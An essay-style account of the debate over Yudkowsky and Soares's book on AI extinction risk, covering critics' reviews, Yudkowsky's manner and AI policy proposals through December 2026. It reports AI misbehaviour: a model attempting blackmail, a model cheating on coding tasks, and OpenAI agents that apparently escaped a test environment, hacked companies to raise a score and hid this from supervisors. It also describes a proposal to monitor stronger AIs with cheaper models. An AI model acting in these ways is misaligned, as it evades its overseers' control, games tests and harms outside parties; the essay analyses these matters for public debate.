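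One commenter on the post thought people were talking past each other because the book is both a set of arguments and an attempt to change how the world discusses AI. In the commenter's view, people who judge it as argument mind that it skips the best objections and think a reviewer ought to list them, while people who judge it as a campaign mind that others who want nearly the same outcome are publicly criticizing it. The commenter thought this led each side to doubt the other's competence and good faith.

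Shlegeris told Bensinger that people at MIRI tended to respond to what they thought a criticism was meant to signal, when the critic was simply making the criticism. This fits the quarrel over MacAskill's review well, because Bensinger had taken MacAskill's sentence about the importance of takeover risk as a way of giving extra force to a negative review.

### One objection or several

In the comments on *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, one reader doubted that the critics even agreed with one another. The reader suggested that people who each rejected a different part of the book basically accepted its thesis and disagreed only on nuance. Soares had said at an event that he wished people who thought the book was right except for one part would argue with those who objected only to another. Shlegeris answered that his main complaints were very similar to those of MacAskill, Piper and most of the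 people whose views on AI safety he respected. The reader then compared the three, with these results:

| Subject | Shlegeris | MacAskill | Piper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with evolution | Liked it, though it omits some differences | Objected to the missing differences | Not discussed |
| Sudden jumps in ability | No apparent comment | Objected | No apparent comment |
| How the world will have changed by the critical try | A serious gap | A serious gap | A gap, but not critical |
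| Whether some AI will attempt a takeover | Likely | Not much evidence | Likely |
| The book's policies | Disliked them | Disliked them | Much more in favour of a ban |

The reader found no specific point that all three agreed on. They came closest to agreeing that the book isn't explicit or convincing enough about aligning AI step by step.

The table probably understates the overlap, because MacAskill, Piper and Shlegeris all had doubts about a sudden jump, though only MacAskill emphasized them. In The Argument, Piper called the idea that a company could stumble into superintelligence overnight the weakest part of the book's case. In a footnote about Sable, Shlegeris wrote that a company would probably increase the number of chips working in parallel gradually. He added that an incautious company would probably have met with disaster anyway.

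Shlegeris said he had talked with both of the others a lot, and that all three held similar positions but had emphasised different disagreements. The exception was that he was less hopeful than Piper that AIs without goals of their own could replace the dangerous kind. Other people can't check those conversations, but his answer is plausible because a short review leaves out most of what its author thinks.

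The reader was also too quick to treat scattered objections as agreement. If an argument needs five steps and five critics each reject a different one, none of them accepts the conclusion. But the comparison shows that no single step met much united opposition in print, which made it harder for MIRI to know what to answer.

### Complaints about the writing

Shakeel Hashim partly agreed with Soares and Bensinger, as they had wanted critics to, but was still one of the book's harshest reviewers. In Transformer's *Book Review*, he wrote that companies must at some point stop advancing towards superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. He called the book a chore to read, with "torturous sentence structures" and a smug tone. He complained that it spends five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl but doesn't properly explain technical terms such as chain of thought.

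Hashim thought this mattered because the book asks for such drastic measures and its style does "not project competence". He also thought the book described its policies in the most shocking way possible, when it could have noted that all international agreements implicitly depend on military force instead of just talking about bombing data centres.

A commenter found it confusing that the reviewer had put style ahead of substance, and asked which arguments he disputed. The reviewer had disputed one, asking why an AI would exterminate people when people keep monkeys around. The commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of primate species. That is a good answer to the comparison with monkeys, but a reviewer can accept an argument and still expect its presentation to put people off.

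Readers disagreed a lot about the prose. Shlegeris enjoyed it throughout and said he didn't find the sentences torturous at all. Mowshowitz reported early ratings of 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, though people who choose to buy and rate a book like this are hardly typical.

Darren McKee had hoped the new book would replace *Uncontrollable*, his own earlier introduction to AI risk for general readers. He decided that it didn't, and acknowledged his conflict of interest. He found the parables about aliens too much like science fiction, whereas his own book had used baking, pizza and smartphones. He also wanted far more on how governments and companies would respond to an eight-chip limit, which seemed laughable to him at first sight.

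McKee thought the book should have been at least 20% longer. A commenter guessed that this would have cost it about 20% of its readers and convinced roughly another 5% of those who remained. On those figures, if the shorter book convinces a fraction *c* of its readers, the longer one does better when

0.8 × (*c* + 0.05) > *c*,

which is true whenever *c* is below 20%. The commenter's guess therefore supports the shorter book only if it was already convincing more than a fifth of its readers. McKee doubted that the extra length would lose many readers at all, and nobody had data.

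A MIRI employee told McKee that these had been close decisions and that Soares had made most of them. The employee hadn't liked the Sable story either, and thought the last part could have used more from MIRI's governance team. But the employee also worried that well-wishers who predicted a poor public response might help cause one.

### Yudkowsky's manner

Other complaints concerned how Yudkowsky treated people who were already trying to reduce the danger. In December 2025, an admirer of his writing who was thinking about MIRI's fundraising asked on LessWrong, *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments?* The admirer remembered him saying that effective altruists had the intelligence of a houseplant if they had shortened their AI timelines only after ChatGPT came out. When the admirer recommended the book, people's opinions of Yudkowsky affected whether they were willing to read it.

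Yudkowsky replied that this was wrong. Someone had asked whether people got credit for forecasting in 2025 that advanced AI was less than 30 years away, and he had answered that such a forecast only showed more intelligence than a potted plant. The admirer accepted the correction but noted that readers had voted the comment down to −43, so many of them had presumably felt insulted too.

Yudkowsky also wrote that being "very polite about the house burning down wasn't working" and that being less polite took less time, though it might not work either. He said he was tired, and that his alternative to being impolite was to stop talking. MIRI's main plan was for other people to speak to the audiences he put off.

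Some readers defended Yudkowsky's rudeness as useful. One argued that people take more care to understand an opponent who punishes them for misrepresenting him. Another thought derision signals that others should not cooperate with bad work, and that polite disagreement weakens this signal. Someone replied that if Yudkowsky meant that, he should say so openly and argue for it, since otherwise others would defer to him.

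One commenter said that almost everyone who argues online a lot, including Shlegeris, sometimes snaps at people, and pointed out that most of Yudkowsky's public writing that year was the book and its website, which contained no snapping. Shlegeris disagreed after looking through about a hundred of his own recent LessWrong comments. He estimated that Yudkowsky's median comment on the site was about as abrasive as his own 98th-percentile comment. They could both be right, since the commenter was counting all of Yudkowsky's public writing and Shlegeris was counting only his LessWrong comments.

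Another critic thought the real problem was that Yudkowsky insulted his allies in effective altruism, a movement that had funded and staffed much of the field. Others answered that he didn't consider them good allies. That may explain the insults, but they still hurt a campaign that needs support from people who disagree with part of it.

Shlegeris had answered the question much more bluntly. He called Yudkowsky "really rude and uninterested in behaving civilly" and said Yudkowsky judged people partly by how much they agreed with him. Shlegeris wouldn't recommend giving money to MIRI because he feared it would amplify Yudkowsky's influence. He liked and respected many of its staff but thought they should work elsewhere. He was also grateful to Yudkowsky for building the rationalist community, and said Yudkowsky had generally treated him kindly in person.

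A MIRI employee was puzzled because Shlegeris had called it "a shocking oversight" in September that nobody had written such a book earlier. Shlegeris had also told readers then that he didn't love its authors as public representatives of AI safety. Soon afterwards, he had become more bothered by the thesis because he and others had to warn that it was overblown whenever they recommended the book.

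He now explained that he had always seen large drawbacks in Yudkowsky becoming more influential. Before the book came out, he had thought it might win enough attention to outweigh them. By December he believed it had done less to change public opinion than *AI 2027*, the forecasters' scenario, so he gave the drawbacks more weight. Discussions with other people had also lowered his opinion of the book somewhat, but he said this wasn't a big factor. He admitted that Yudkowsky had recently made him angry, and that he wouldn't otherwise have said this in public.

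The MIRI employee agreed that the visible impact of *AI 2027* had so far been greater than the book's. But the employee was more hopeful about the book's future, and was watching its sales, its readership and whether universities assigned it. Yudkowsky was going to do less of MIRI's public communication in the coming year because of his health and stamina. One reader thought this was a mistake, since Yudkowsky's TIME article had worked better than anything else MIRI had done for a while.

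## How positions moved from October 2025 to December 2026

Five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter for a six-month pause, released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted almost 65,000 signers, including AI researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first among signers who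 also include Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

The signers want much the same thing as Yudkowsky and Soares, and they would end the prohibition on nearly the same condition that MIRI's governance team wrote into its draft a month later. Their extra condition, public support, fits Piper's argument that nobody has consented to the risk. But the statement doesn't call for chip limits, inspections or airstrikes, and it gives no estimate of the danger. Hinton could sign it although his own estimates of the risk were well below those of MIRI's leaders. The signatures show that many people would accept a ban in principle, but not how many of them would accept inspectors in a university laboratory.

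### Later reviews

Two long reviews that autumn went over much of the same ground as Collier and MacAskill, but each added something.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, published theirs on November 25. They aren't safety critics in the sense that Shlegeris and Nanda are. They begin by noting that their critics expect Mechanize's work to destroy the world.

On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and chatbots driving users into delusions. They write that these look just like what one would expect of AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things too, as Collier had said of Sydney. They now also object that no observation could count against the theory. When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares call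 this very weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance a model has alien drives, and expects 5% of conversations to go badly if it does and 1% if it doesn't. One bad conversation raises the probability of alien drives to 83%, while one good conversation lowers it only to 49%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence without contradicting themselves. But they still have to count good behaviour as evidence, and it adds up. If each conversation were an independent test, 100 good ones in a row would bring the probability below 2%.

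Conversations with a weak model are not independent, because the same training lies behind all of them, and they reveal little about what the model would do if it were strong enough to take over. The cookies seem harmless mainly because people have long experience of coworkers, hardly any of whom were poisoners. Barnett and colleagues are right that the book needs to say what evidence would count against it, but their example relies on that experience, and nobody has anything like it with superintelligence.

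They also distrusted the comparison with evolution for a more specific reason. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every weight in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think this is closer to how a brain learns, and point out that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up condemning it. The example makes precise training seem possible, but it doesn't show that developers can do it, because a child already has human instincts for its upbringing to work on and a new network has only random weights.

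A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the argument about alien preferences was a distraction. A human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, the commenter argued, because that person would want things other people don't. On this view, showing that an AI's bad behaviour is humanlike does little to help Barnett and colleagues' case.

In December, Kraus asked how everybody else would behave while AI improved, a question the safety critics had mostly addressed only in principle. In the story of Sable, the company does no real safety testing, hundreds of businesses adopt the model just as carelessly, and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus found this unrealistic for 2025 and much less plausible for a world with AI as strong as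 Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks", and Kraus thought it would take another book to establish that.

Kraus also proposed using fast, inexpensive language models to read everything a stronger AI writes, including its memories and emails, and look for signs of malice. This might not stop a superintelligence, but it would make it harder for a less capable AI to plot while doing alignment research.

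In January 2026, a LessWrong post collected the book's arguments and the main objections to them. The person who chose it for the site's curated list found the objections unpersuasive, often because of arguments that the book leaves out or covers too briefly. The curator wished the post had included criticisms by Shlegeris and Greenblatt, whose views were much closer to the curator's own and therefore harder to dismiss. This is only one person's view, but it suggests why the field paid so much more attention to the argument among people who already agreed about most things than to the argument with Mechanize.

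### The escape at OpenAI and the employees' letter

A shock of the kind Kraus expected came in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. More than a thousand agents were involved. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

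The incident fits more than one theory. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks, and these agents acted to raise their score, not to take control of the world. But Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that training for success would produce AIs that get around whatever is in their way, and these agents together got around many obstacles. The evidence on Kraus's question is also mixed. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which nobody manages to do in the story of Sable, but this took nearly two weeks, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

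People in the industry reacted quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own model training. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for some of the new capabilities.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of first signers in its title, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 a day later. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count by company:

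| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers come from LinkedIn, so the shares are rough. Most employees didn't sign, but senior employees signed at a much higher rate.

The signers warned that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anybody to slow down. Their position is close to keeping the option to slow AI down later, which MacAskill and Shlegeris had said in 2025 they would value, and to the book's fallback for governments that aren't ready to stop. Nanda, who had found the book badly overconfident, signed. He wrote that coordinating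 a change of pace might be needed and would take preparation, so making sure "there's the *option* is obviously good".

Mowshowitz thought the drafting was masterful. The signers wrote "pace" rather than "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and asked for preparation without saying how large the danger was, so people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI employee signed while opposing any stop and looking forward to living alongside many superintelligences.

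Despite the careful wording, opponents still lumped the signers together with people who want much more. Mowshowitz reported that many ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down, some complained of "international tyranny", and others grouped the signers with campaigners against data centres. This supports his 2025 view that opponents would attribute the most extreme position to everyone, whatever moderates wrote. The episode also shows that moderates can attract powerful allies by distancing themselves from a shutdown, even if they can't satisfy their opponents.

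### Who moved after July

Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but still "softpedaling". He particularly disliked the first sentence, in which the signers write that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. He took this as a polite way of saying experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would be closed immediately. He saw little use in "security measures" or "oversight" once AIs are rapidly improving themselves, and he would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

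He nevertheless called the letter progress, said he was glad it existed and thanked its organisers. The bridge comparison relies only on the disagreement among experts, which is close to the weaker thesis that Shlegeris would have backed. Soares had not softened his demand, but the comparison gave people with estimates much lower than MIRI's near certainty a reason to accept it.

Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's replacement sentence but thought "stop" would have lost the organisers a lot of signatures. Before the attack on Hugging Face, he would have said that forcing companies to slow down was premature and that the tools for it were poor. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe misalignment problems, and that the field was at or near a critical point. He still put most of his hope in preparing for coordinated action.

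Wildeford read the letter as almost "a call for help" from people under competitive pressure to release products faster than they could control them. He also said, "I don't think anyone wants to stop AI now", but Soares plainly did. In 2025 Wildeford had praised the book while warning about the downsides of a shutdown, and his comments on the letter reflect both views.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, became substantially more optimistic about how carefully people would act. The letter was his main reason, though he stressed that his probabilities were guesses.

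Another person Mowshowitz quotes had changed their mind about slowing down, for a reason that bears on the old argument between Greenblatt and Habryka. This person used to think a slowdown was pointless, since pausing for a year at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. But AI agents had since sped up the best alignment researchers so much that another six months "might decide how this goes". If AI makes safety researchers four times faster, a six-month delay gives them two years' worth of work at the old pace. That makes a delay more valuable later than in 2025, provided researchers can keep using the AI while development of stronger models is paused. This reasoning supports preparing for a slowdown and starting it at the right moment, which only works if somebody can recognise that moment.

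The research that Mowshowitz recommended as a starting point for the brakes included MIRI's finding that a model's internal numbers can be reproduced bit for bit if an operator reports enough information about the run. That would help with the reruns that Scher and colleagues wanted inspectors to do. If reruns of honestly declared runs match exactly, any mismatch indicates an error or a false declaration, and inspectors don't have to argue about how much difference to tolerate. The same technique would work for a treaty or a much milder agreement.

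### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei's position came closest to an official alternative to the treaty. In February 2026 he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI down if other countries did too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that others would also pause. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing very fast while legislators barely acted. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he asked for mandatory testing for dangers including loss of control and automated AI research.

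In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies take in outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry control the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human involvement), and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

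He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's first reason is a strong objection to a halt by America alone, but a much weaker one to the book's treaty, which China would also have to join. Amodei himself wants an agreement with China. How much his second reason matters depends on the size of the risk. So most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares comes from his third reason, where he makes Shlegeris's point in different words. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people train, examine and hold back their models, and that the right choices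 can make it very small.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody can find out whether the choices were right until it is too late. The value of Amodei's promise to stop depends on how well Anthropic can detect its own mistakes while its models are still controllable. Outside evaluators should help with that, since they have less reason than employees to hope for good news.

His plan also relies on a different kind of inspection from the treaty's. Evaluators inside a company can see what its researchers are doing, so they could enforce a limit on how fast AI improves AI, which inspectors can't do by counting chips. But evaluators can work only where a company lets them in or a government can force it to. The treaty's inspectors count chips because they can do that even when the state that owns the chips isn't trusted.

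Other critics asked why Amodei should be the one to propose the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and noted that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the first essay. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf didn't think the industry should be allowed to police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the second essay had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

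In November, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested basing shared safety limits on his measure of how well models predict text. Unlike the treaty's limits on computation, a limit on what a model can do doesn't become looser every time somebody finds a better algorithm. But a company can measure a model's ability only after training at least part of it, so inspectors would have to stop a run partway through, whereas under MIRI's draft they could stop it before it starts. Kaplan's objection about later training also applies to Pachocki's limit.

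### A ban in Congress and an accord at the White House

Sanders went much further than the companies. In April he broke with both parties' habit of treating AI as a race with China and brought together American and Chinese researchers to discuss the "existential threat", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). He had also proposed, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to stop building AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. He and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23, as Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported.

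The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also pursue agreements to prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence.

In some ways the bill is stricter than the book, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a permanent ban. Its definition of superintelligence is also much wider than the book's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts an AI as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already in use in 2026 met that definition, whereas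 MIRI's draft explicitly lets people keep their existing models.

The bill is weaker in other ways. It would bind people under American law and leave the rest of the world to later diplomacy. The pause might last only as long as it takes to set up an agency. Because the ban depends on what a system can do rather than how much computation went into it, the agency would also have to judge in advance what a training run will produce, as it would under Piper's version of a ban.

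The government moved in another direction on September 29, six days after the bill's unveiling, when President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

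The proposals differ from MIRI's treaty in what they would stop and for how long:

| Proposal | What it would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, worldwide | Experts agree that alignment methods would work on superintelligence |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not specified |
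| Amodei's outline | Full recursive self-improvement, through speed limits | Not a halt |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Permanent; the wider pause ends once an agency has rules |
| White House accord | Nothing | Not a halt |

MacAskill had doubted that a worldwide ban would ever happen, and by December 2026 nothing had proved him wrong. Two members of Congress can introduce a bill that has little chance of passing. But it had become harder to defend the claim that everybody knows a halt is impossible, which MacAskill's potential donor and others had treated as a reason to ignore the subject. The heads of leading companies were discussing how to slow down, and some of their researchers were discussing a halt.

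The treaty may also have come slightly closer. Amodei mentions in a footnote that the White House had taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of the two countries inspecting each other's data centres, but Scher and colleagues had included exchanging information among the first steps on their slower route.

### How much the book had to do with it

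The book entered two of The New York Times's bestseller lists, for hardcover nonfiction and for print and e-books combined, on October 5, 2025. The rankings are good evidence that people bought it in its first weeks, but weaker evidence that they finished it or changed their minds.

The book is harder to find in the politics of 2026. Sanders and Casar mention neither the book nor MIRI in their announcement or their summary. They cite the escape at OpenAI, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the companies' earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. The data centre bill starts with warnings from company leaders and from Hinton and Bengio, then cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and 2025 statement. When Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators in September, the speakers were to be Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's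 *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

The wording of the employees' letter also suggests an influence other than the book. Its signers worried most about AIs automating AI research, and Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately left a runaway process of that kind out of Sable's takeover. Such a process is central to *AI 2027*, which Shlegeris already thought had changed opinion more than the book had. But the signers could have got the idea without either text, since Anthropic, in endorsing the letter, referred to its own research on self-improving AI from the month before.

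The book's influence may have been less direct. Ladish, who had once argued against MIRI's "death with dignity" mindset, appeared in a viral video with Sanders about superhuman AI and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described him as part of a drive by some people in AI safety to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilization. The drive included sponsored posts, work with popular YouTube creators and an eight-week fellowship for experienced ones. MIRI had wanted this sort of campaign since 2024. The book may have encouraged it, or the book and the campaign may both have come from the same change of mood after ChatGPT.

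Readers of Mowshowitz's post on the letter disagreed about whether such public appeals affect policy. One compared the signers to the physicists who built nuclear weapons but had little say when they opposed them. That reader thought open letters work when employees use them to press their own managers. Another, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials know they can't judge the subject themselves and need credible people to give them political cover. A book by two men who had been predicting disaster for years gives them less cover than a warning from the companies' own chief scientists.
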